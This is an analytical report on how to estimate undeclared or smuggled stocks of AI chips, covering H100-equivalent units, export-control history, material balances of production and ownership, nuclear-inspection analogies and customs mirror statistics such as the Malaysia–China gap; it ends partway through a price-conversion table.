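# Estimating undeclared stocks of AI chips

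## What is being counted

An undeclared stock of AI chips is one that its holder has not reported to a body entitled to know about it, such as a government that controls exports or an inspectorate that a future treaty might set up. Analysts borrow many of their methods from older attempts to estimate hidden quantities, such as the size of the heroin trade or the number of illegal firearms in a country. They subtract the chips they can locate from the chips that factories made, compare customs records, scale up known smuggling cases and look for physical traces such as electricity use. To produce a usable figure, they first have to decide which chips to count and in what unit.

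### The chips and why holdings matter

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models by doing very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The American company Nvidia sells the most, and its H100, launched in late 2022, has become the usual reference point. Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese-designed line, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Operators usually mount eight chips in a server or 72 in a rack and wire the machines together.

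Governments care about chip holdings because computing power limits which AI models a country can build and how widely it can run them. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that one frontier model needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. It linked such models to weaponisable biological and chemical research and to autonomous cyberattacks. The scale has since grown. At the end of 2025, the American company xAI alone had computing power comparable to about 660,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

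Nobody has kept a count of AI chips, though they should be easier to count than most contraband because a handful of firms make them and each chip has a known model and price. In 2023 CNAS warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be.

### The H100-equivalent

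Chips differ so much in power that a bare count misleads. Analysts therefore convert each model into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express its computing power as a number of H100s. The yardstick is the peak rate of 8-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low precision that suits much AI work. An H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion such operations per second, so:

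H100e per chip = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a dataset of chip shipments that applies this conversion throughout. One entry covers an estimated 147,645 A100s, the model before the H100, shipped in early 2022. An A100 peaks at 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 ÷ 1,979 is 0.3153. Multiplying by the number of chips gives roughly 46,550 H100e, which matches the dataset's figure of 46,554. Google's older TPU v3, at 123 trillion operations per second, comes to 0.062 H100e, so about sixteen of them equal one H100.

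The unit measures peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach, and leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, yet You and colleagues put the two in a single category. No 8-bit rating has been published for Huawei's 910C, so they double its 16-bit rating and arrive at about 0.8 H100e per chip. The word "chip" can also mislead. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. The usual count, by package, was three million.

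### Smuggled, rented and hidden chips

Public debate often runs together three things that an estimate has to keep apart.

Smuggled chips have physically entered a country in violation of another country's export controls. They usually get there by diversion, which means moving goods out of a legal supply chain to a forbidden buyer or place. For example, a company in Singapore or Malaysia might order servers lawfully and then pass them on to China, deceiving the exporter and BIS. The Chinese government may know where the chips are, since selling them inside China breaks no Chinese law.

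In remote access, a user rents chips that stay abroad and reaches them over a network. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal basis for this to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion, which held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014, so until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

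Hidden chips are those that a state would leave off a declaration to a treaty inspector. Researchers have proposed agreements that would require such declarations, but no treaty on compute is in force yet. Hidden chips could include hardware obtained legally. China legally imported about 220,000 H100e of Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down model made for the Chinese market, and Huawei makes its own chips. A government could conceal either from an inspector. It could also declare every smuggled chip it knew of, and those chips would then no longer count as undeclared under the treaty.

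Megaspeed's purchases show how hard it can be to tell which category a chip belongs in. Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the firm imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, of which an Nvidia audit found about 86,000. US officials suspect that some of the rest went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that visits to further warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, without publishing a number. The 50,000 chips missing from the audit could have been smuggled, rented out or in storage, and each possibility would put them in a different total. The count also depends on the unit. Epoch AI converts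 the same 50,000 chips into about 111,000 H100e because it assumes most of them are Blackwell models.

Remote access also makes it unclear whose stock a chip belongs to. A server in Malaysia with a Singaporean owner and a Chinese tenant counts towards Malaysia by location, Singapore by ownership and China by use. Epoch AI counts by location and excludes chips rented abroad. Grunewald includes them, which is partly why he estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

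Nearly all the public evidence concerns smuggling, mostly to China, and comes from indictments, court filings and reporters who have talked to dealers. There is a little evidence about other destinations. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, describes a reseller in Foshan that used Telegram to offer 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, then in Malaysia, for delivery to Russia through Hong Kong. The advertisement does not prove that the servers were sold.

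This lopsided record limits what anyone can infer about a state hiding chips from inspectors. Dealers in smuggled chips advertise and talk because they need customers, which lets reporters find them. A government stocking a secret data centre does not need customers, so rates and patterns drawn from the smuggling trade may make state concealment look easier to detect than it would be.

### The controls that shaped the incentives

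Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on when it crossed the border, because the United States has several times changed which chips its export controls cover.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first broad limits on China's purchases of high-end chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that stayed within the limits.
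- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and brought the A800 and H800 under them. The new chip rule took effect on 16 November, as the National Law Review (2023) noted, and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China. CNAS guessed at the time that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands, and expected more to follow.
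- April 2025: NVIDIA (2025) reported that the US government had told it on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence for China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments. The *Financial Times* later put smuggling between April and July at more than $1 billion. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.
- December 2025: The US government agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now judges applications case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal, and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. By Grunewald's estimate only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China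 by November 2026.
- November 2026: A rule in force from 19 November extended the controls to remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that exporters now need a licence when they know that chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

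The remote-access threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure that multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule aims to prevent buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, so the lawfulness of past rentals is now in some dispute.

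A shipment of H800s that reached Shanghai in September 2023 counts as a legal import, but an identical shipment in December counts as smuggled because the export rules changed in between. The rules also affect the incentive to smuggle. Banning a popular model pushes buyers towards the black market, while a legal alternative draws some of them back, so a smuggling rate measured in one period may not hold in the next.

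### Stocks, flows and the ways in

A stock is the number of chips held on a given date. A flow is the number arriving or leaving over a period. The two are easy to confuse: Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, is a cumulative flow, and it still includes any chip that has since burned out. The equation that links them is simple bookkeeping:

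S(t) = S(t−1) + A(t) − R(t)

Here S(t) is the undeclared stock at the end of a period, S(t−1) is the stock at the end of the previous period, and A(t) and R(t) are the arrivals and retirements during the period.

Chips enter the undeclared stock by three routes. Diverted imports are the best documented. Unreported domestic production is harder to see, and estimates of even the reported output differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascend chips, the investment firm Bernstein at 700,000 and the research firm SemiAnalysis at about 805,000. You et al. suspect that the lowest figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, since Huawei had also relied on imported silicon and memory. The third route is false paperwork, where an owner writes off an old chip as scrap but keeps it running.

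Suppose a country begins a year with an undeclared stock of 100,000 H100e. Over the year it diverts 30,000 from imports, makes 5,000 without reporting them and keeps 5,000 that it claims to have scrapped. If 5% of the opening stock (5,000) fails and is retired, the undeclared stock at the end of the year is 135,000.

The retirement rate matters more with each passing year. CNAS estimated a rate of roughly 5% a year for the A100 by taking the maker's specification and assuming that chips in heavy use fail about five times as often. It also cited a study of Titan, an older American supercomputer whose processors failed at about 28% a year. With the same 40,000 arrivals every year, the stock after three years is about 200,000 H100e at the 5% rate and about 127,000 at the 28% rate. You et al. put a chip's typical life at three to six years but do not model retirements, which does little harm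 while most chips are new. Chips that fail are not always retired, because an owner who cannot lawfully buy replacements has good reason to repair old chips and keep them in service.

### Detection, interception and simulation

Analysts see only part of the flow, so they need to estimate how large that part is. The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that becomes known to authorities or journalists. The interception rate is the share that someone physically stops on the way. Suppose a smuggler sends 1,000 chips in ten equal consignments, and customs officers seize the last one along with records that reveal the other nine. The interception rate is 10% and the detection rate is 100%. Epoch AI makes the same point about repeat offenders, so it assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit trades.

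An analyst estimates the total by dividing the number of known chips by the detection rate. If 100,000 chips are known and the rate is 25%, the total is 400,000. At 80% it is 125,000, and at 10% it is a million. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so the estimate depends largely on the rate the analyst assumes.

Monte Carlo simulation carries such doubts through a calculation. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, and a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. When You and colleagues used this method to estimate Huawei's 2024 output, they were unsure how many chips the company had shipped and how fast the chips ran, since published ratings for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit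 operations per second. Their simulation gave 180,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

Such an interval is only as reliable as the ranges used to produce it. If an analyst sets every detection rate too high, the estimated total will be too low, even after ten thousand runs, and the interval will not reflect the error.

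## Counting by subtraction: chips made, sold and located

A material balance is the most direct way to look for missing chips. The analyst starts with every chip that factories have made, takes away every chip that has a known place, and treats the remainder as unlocated:

U = P − I − L − R

The number of chips unaccounted for is U = P − I − L − R, where P is production to date, I is the stock still with makers and server assemblers, L is the number held by known owners, and R is the number scrapped. U should include undeclared chips, but it also includes every lawful chip whose owner nobody has identified. Analysts can calculate U without an informant or a seizure, but they need accurate figures for the other four terms, because any error in those carries over into U.

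### Chips made

An AI chip is an assembly of parts from several factories. A logic die does the arithmetic, and a factory prints many such dies on one silicon wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and scarce kind of memory, sit beside the die. A packaging plant then mounts the parts on a shared base. The scarcest part limits output:

chips made = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (packages completed) and (working memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

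Each Nvidia Blackwell GPU uses two dies and eight memory stacks. With one million working dies and three million working stacks, Nvidia could build only 375,000 GPUs, and a quarter of the dies would be left over until it got more memory.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset that tracks advanced wafers and packaging from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as well as HBM, through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI works backwards from estimated chip sales to the components those chips must have used, then compares the result with other analysts' estimates of supply. The comparison would expose a sales figure that implied more memory than the industry made, but it is too coarse to locate a few hundred thousand chips, partly because manufacturers seldom publish their yields (the share of parts that work).

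Packaging data gave an accurate estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales dataset, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast in February 2025 that about 1.1 million would be made that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart implied that 2024 output was about a quarter of 2025's, which brings the total to roughly 1.4 million. A year later Amazon announced just over 1.4 million. Epoch had meanwhile arrived at 2.5 million by estimating the chips in two large data centres and guessing what share of Amazon's fleet they held. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the dataset records the cut to 1.4 million in March 2026. At about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100, the revision removed roughly 730,000 H100e.

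### Chips sold

Production figures are mostly private, but listed companies have to publish their revenue, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from Nvidia's accounts. It starts with quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, which totalled $102.3 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2025, and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It divides the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its average price.

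Prices are the weakest input. Nvidia last published a list price for a flagship AI product in 2020, for a server. Large buyers get discounts, and some revenue comes from whole servers that cost more than the chips inside them. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200 sold outside China. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The difference of about 800,000 chips is larger than Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e.

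Nvidia's disclosures provide a partial check on Epoch's model. Huang announced 3 million Blackwells and 4 million H100s and H200s, excluding China from both figures. Epoch's model had 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few, and 4.3 million of the older chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the missing Blackwells amount to over a million H100e, and the extra older chips offset only about 300,000 of that. The check is also not fully independent. When Epoch corrected a coding error that had made its prices too high, its count of H100s and H200s rose above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions and the total hardly changed.

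Chips from other designers have to be estimated differently. Google does not report how many of its TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates how much of the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, comes from Google. It then divides that amount by a price per chip estimated from manufacturing costs and profit margins. In January 2026, Epoch changed its assumptions about which TPU models were in production when, which raised its estimate of the number of chips by only 5% but its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

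Epoch estimates that more than 10 million H100e were sold in 2025 and about 20 million since 2022. It leaves out several smaller lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's stock, or less than about 2 million H100e. Most of its 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span about a factor of two. Many of these errors cancel when the estimates are added, but a price error repeated across several quarters does not.

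### Chips located

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership dataset relies mainly on Nvidia's statements that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and on financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides. For 2025 it attributes 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

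Revenue shares have to be turned into chip shares, because big buyers pay less per chip. If buyers with a share h of the market get a discount d, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If these companies account for half the market and the discount is 5–10%, the adjustment factor is 1.03 to 1.06. For every 10 million H100e assigned to them, the adjustment subtracts another 300,000 to 600,000 from the remainder.

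A few owners disclose enough for their chips to be counted separately. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The added capacity averages 1,472 watts per added chip, including the rest of the server. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, so Epoch converted megawatts into chips using the watts per chip of each model. Including chips bought but not yet installed, the total came to about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. As a check, Epoch estimated that the fleet should have earned $4.93 billion in rent during 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

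Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips is not assigned to a named owner and falls into a category called "Other". Most of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, and some to national computing projects, laboratories and firms that buy for their own use. Tesla alone disclosed 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the dataset says it does not track which country the chips are in, so a chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known.

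Smuggled chips are presumably in "Other" too, since Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia did not mistake them for sales to its largest customers. But Epoch estimated smuggling separately, not by subtraction, and added the estimate to the ownership dataset at the end of April 2026. The remainder is so much larger than the number of smuggled chips that it gives little more than a loose upper limit.

Timing makes the remainder more uncertain. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the machines may take weeks or months more to reach a data centre and start work. Sales in 2025 averaged more than 800,000 H100e a month. With a one-month lag, an analyst who compares chips sold with chips installed by the end of December could count a month's output as missing. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of the year, which belongs in I, not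 U.

### The error in the remainder

A 5% error in a total of 20 million H100e is 1 million, about one and a half times the median smuggling estimate of 660,000. How much of that error ends up in the remainder, U, depends on how the analyst counted the known owners' chips. If inspectors had counted them all on site, the whole million would fall into U. If the analyst had instead assigned known owners a fixed 75% of sales, U would absorb only a quarter of it, or 250,000. However, the second method is vulnerable to errors in the shares. Each percentage point moves 200,000 H100e into or out of U, so an error of just over three points would hide 660,000 H100e or add that many that don't exist.

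Such an error has already occurred. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership dataset reports that, on 15 April 2026, it corrected a calculation that had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the remainder, "Other". The dataset had counted these chips twice, which inflated both the remainder and the world total by about 1 million H100e. The correction brought the owners' total back into line with the separate sales total. An analyst who had treated the earlier remainder as a count of hidden chips would have mistaken Oracle's chips for hidden ones.

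### China's own production

The count of chips made in China has to start with components, because Huawei, which designs the largest share of these chips, publishes no sales figures. Some smaller rivals do. Cambricon, a listed company in Beijing, reported selling 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI used revenue from small embedded chips to exclude them, and estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 data-centre chips, or about 29,000 H100 equivalents.

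Huawei's AI chip output is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged that China had enough logic dies in 2025 for about a million 910C chips and almost half a million older 910Bs. They expected only 805,000 chips to ship, because Huawei lacked the HBM to finish the rest. China had obtained about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

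Epoch AI, in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's prospects, used the same stockpile for a small material balance of its own. It ran as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- By the end of 2025 it had put them into about 300,000 910Bs, at four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, at eight. That is 6.08 million stacks in finished chips.
- Packaging succeeded 80% of the time, so those chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
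- The remaining 2.8 million stacks, at eight per chip and the same 80% success rate, would make 280,000 more 910Cs.

The 80% share is an assumption. If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would be enough for 410,000. Changing the share by ten points therefore changes the estimate by almost half.

Epoch raised the figure to 430,000 because it believed that smuggled memory had met part of the need in 2025 and left more of the stockpile unused. It estimated the smuggled quantity from jumps in the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China. It treated all revenue above the usual level as smuggling and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought that this channel had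 closed after they exposed it, though others might exist.

Logic dies complicate the count as well. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that it calls a shell. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. Counting only wafers from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have missed these dies, while adding TSMC's production to SMIC's without checking how many dies had memory would have counted too many chips.

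A limit on chip output inferred from memory supply holds only if the chip's design stays the same. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and doubted that Huawei could reach a million chips without more foreign memory. Epoch later made a similar estimate of 240,000 chips built on Chinese HBM. But it puts Huawei's total for 2026 at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, because Huawei designed half of them, the 950PR, to use a slower type of memory. The other half use Chinese HBM, stockpiled foreign HBM and smuggled HBM. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

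### Plutonium, missiles and warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked with material balances for decades and have a precise vocabulary for the remainder. At a plant that handles plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted anything, because instruments are imperfect and some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves in waste. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard error, σ. A loss must be at least 3.3σ for them to detect it 95% of the time while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5%. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the balance has an error of 1%, σ is 80 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 264 kg. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb might need 8 kg, so enough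 plutonium for 33 bombs could go missing without a clear signal. The physicist Marvin Miller reached a similar result in 1990 for a plant of the size that Japan planned to build at Rokkasho.

Japan's older plant at Tokai had a similar gap. In January 2003 officials reported a shortfall of 206 kg out of the roughly 6,900 kg of plutonium separated there since 1977. Within months they had cut it to 59 kg, largely by recalculating how much plutonium had arrived in the spent fuel and how much had left in waste or decayed. Like Epoch's correction of the Oracle figure, the revision came from better bookkeeping.

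By the IAEA's standard, a balance of the world's chips could reliably reveal a loss of 660,000 H100e only if its standard deviation (σ) were no more than 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the total. If σ were 5%, the smallest detectable loss would be 3.3 million H100e.

The United Nations did far better with Iraq's Scud missiles. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to establish what had become of 819 missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Its January 1999 report to the Security Council set out Iraq's account of them:

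| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 |
| Used in tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq on its own, July and October 1991 | 85 |

Inspectors dug up the remains of the missiles that Iraq had secretly destroyed and confirmed 83 of the 85, leaving two of the 819 imported missiles unaccounted for. The count worked because a single supplier had sold a known number of large, distinct objects to a single buyer, and because inspectors could visit the sites and question the people involved. But the number of missiles used in the war with Iran depended heavily on Iraqi records, and counting imports could not show how many missiles Iraq might have built itself.

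Governments then misread some of the remainders. In September 2002 a British government dossier stated that Iraq had kept up to 20 al-Hussein missiles, a longer-range version of the Scud. After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. UNSCOM's balances for chemical and biological material had also left large quantities unexplained. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against concluding that unaccounted-for weapons existed. The Survey Group found no chemical or biological stockpiles, and much of the discrepancy turned out to come from missing records.

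Western estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, by contrast, were too low. In September 1993 the *New York Times* reported a statement by Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. Mikhailov also put the amount of bomb-grade uranium at more than 1,200 tonnes, well above most Western estimates. The analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen later put the warhead peak nearer 40,000, still about 7,000 above the earlier Western figure.

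Western analysts had no sales records and no access to the factories or storage sites. They could count missile silos, submarines and bombers from satellite images and assign warheads to each, but small tactical weapons and retired warheads in storage were hard to see by satellite. Uranium production was also hard to measure from outside. The analysts therefore had to estimate both the total and the visible part, and subtracting one from the other could not reveal a warhead missing from both.

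### One buyer and the whole world

Like Scud missiles, AI chips can be counted, because each is a separate object that a company made, sold and recorded. Estimates of the world total instead convert chips into dollars and back into chips, which introduces measurement error, as when inspectors have to measure the plutonium in a pipe because they cannot count it.

Subtraction works better for a single buyer. Suppose a cloud company's invoices show 100,000 chips and inspectors find 97,000 in its data centre. Repair records show that 1,200 were returned to the maker, and shipping papers show that 1,500 are on their way to another site. The company then has to explain the remaining 300. Nvidia audited Megaspeed this way. Errors in a physical inspection come from miscounts and false papers, and they need not grow with the price of a chip or the size of the market.

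Calculating the balance for one buyer requires an independent record of what the buyer received. For Nvidia's chips, an inspector could compare the accounts of the maker, the assembler and the distributor. For Huawei's chips sold inside China, the seller, the buyer and the state could all be working together to hide chips, so an inspector would have to estimate the starting figure from wafers and memory, with errors like those in the stockpile calculation. A balance for a declared site also cannot reveal a second site that received its chips from someone else.

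## Comparing customs and procurement records

A chip that crosses a border normally passes through customs in both the exporting and the importing country, and each country keeps its own record. Analysts compare these paired records, called mirror statistics, to find gaps. If a smuggler deceives only one customs office, the gap gives a rough idea of how much got through. The method does not require the maker's sales figures or an audit of the buyer, but customs records have errors of their own.

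### Building the comparison

The analyst starts by choosing product codes. Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing in every country that uses it. Nvidia puts its servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerators, as computer parts, under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds 8471.80, which covers other computer units, and notes that the three codes together include many products unrelated to AI and miss some AI goods.

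Next, the analyst matches the importer's record of purchases from a country with that country's record of sales to the importer:

G = M ÷ (1 + f) − (X + h)

G is the gap, M is what the importer recorded and X is what the exporter recorded sending there directly. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporters usually do not, so f removes these charges. The International Monetary Fund uses a general allowance of 6%, which is probably too high for servers because they are worth so much per kilogram. The last term, h, covers goods that the exporter recorded as going to a third place, such as Hong Kong, and that then went on to the importer.

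Goods that leave in one month often arrive in the next, so analysts compare export and import records over long periods. In January 2025 the United States recorded $5.1 billion of imports from Taiwan under the three codes, while Taiwan recorded $3.7 billion of exports to the United States. In February the US figure was $5.3 billion and Taiwan's was $7.3 billion. The two-month totals differ by only 6%.

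The Federal Reserve's monthly figures also show how far two records can diverge in a trade that neither side had much reason to hide. Added up for January to July 2025, in billions of dollars and rounded, they come to:

| Code | Exports recorded by Taiwan | Imports recorded by the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| 8471.80 | 32.7 | 8.8 |
| 8473.30 | 9.6 | 23.0 |
| All three | 61.5 | 59.4 |

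The two countries agreed on the total to within 4% but put the goods in different categories. An analyst who looked only at category 8471.80 would have found $24 billion of exports that apparently never arrived.

The discrepancies are even larger in wildlife records. Governments that belong to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, report their trade each year to a shared database. In 2005 the conservation researchers Arthur Blundell and Michael Mascia compared that database with US customs records and found substantially different volumes for every group of species in every year they examined. For imports of live coral in 2000, the CITES figure was 376% higher than the customs figure. For conch, customs recorded more than fifty times as much as CITES did. Reporting practices can produce such differences without any smuggling. Some governments report the permits they issued rather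 than actual shipments, so if a trader ships only 600 skins on a permit for 1,000, the records differ by 400.

### The gap between Malaysia and China

Epoch AI applied the method to AI servers in September 2026. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is $3.2 billion, or about $3.0 billion after a 6% allowance for freight. Neither figure accounts for goods sent through third places.

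The gap is in the direction that smuggling would produce, since a dealer has reason to deceive Malaysian customs and little reason to deceive Chinese customs. In one shipment that Malaysian officers intercepted, the exporter had declared servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The route is also well documented. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

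But several other things could produce part of the gap:

- Chinese customs generally attributes imports to the country that made them, while an exporter records the destination it knows about. If a factory in Penang sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong who sends it on to Shenzhen, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. If $500 million of servers took that route, h would be $0.5 billion and the gap would shrink to about $2.5 billion.
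- The two countries may use different codes for the same machines, as Taiwan and the United States did. If the gap remained after the analyst added the neighbouring codes, misclassification could not explain it.
- Export statistics normally leave out goods that only pass through a country, but a Chinese importer might still name Malaysia as the source.
- Importers sometimes overstate prices to move money out of China past its limits on capital transfers. That is fraud, but no chips are missing.

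Even if a server did leave Malaysia unrecorded, it might not contain a restricted chip, because the codes also cover ordinary servers. Mirror statistics are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* reaches the same conclusion about the gaps between Chinese records and those of a trading partner, which have shifted since 2020. Tariffs, pandemic disruption, relocated factories and measurement drift are all plausible causes of that shift.

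Individual export declarations would help more than national totals. On 19 November 2026, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported, and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Investigators with each declaration could check whether an exporter named Hong Kong as the destination or declared a server as another product.

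The gap also affects estimates of where the world's chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and domestic production records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power sold since 2022. The database puts the United States at 72% and China at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Any such calculation would count a smuggled server in Malaysia's total if Malaysia recorded its arrival but not its departure, unless the analyst manually reassigned it.

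### From dollars to chips

A gap in dollars becomes a number of chips only when the analyst assumes a price:

H100e = G × s ÷ p × 8 × r

Here s is the share of the gap that consists of AI servers, p is the price of a server with eight chips, and r is the computing power of each chip in H100e. Liu reported in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, through a Malaysian broker for $120 million. That is a black-market price of $400,000 a server, or $50,000 a chip. At a legal price of $30,000 a chip, eight H100s cost $240,000, not counting the rest of the server.

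For newer Blackwell chips, the calculation below assumes $500,000 per server and 2.5 H100e per chip. It uses a gap of $3.0 billion and assumes that all of it is AI servers (s = 1).

| Contents and price of a server | Servers | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at $400,000 | 7,500 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Eight H100s at $240,000 | 12,500 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
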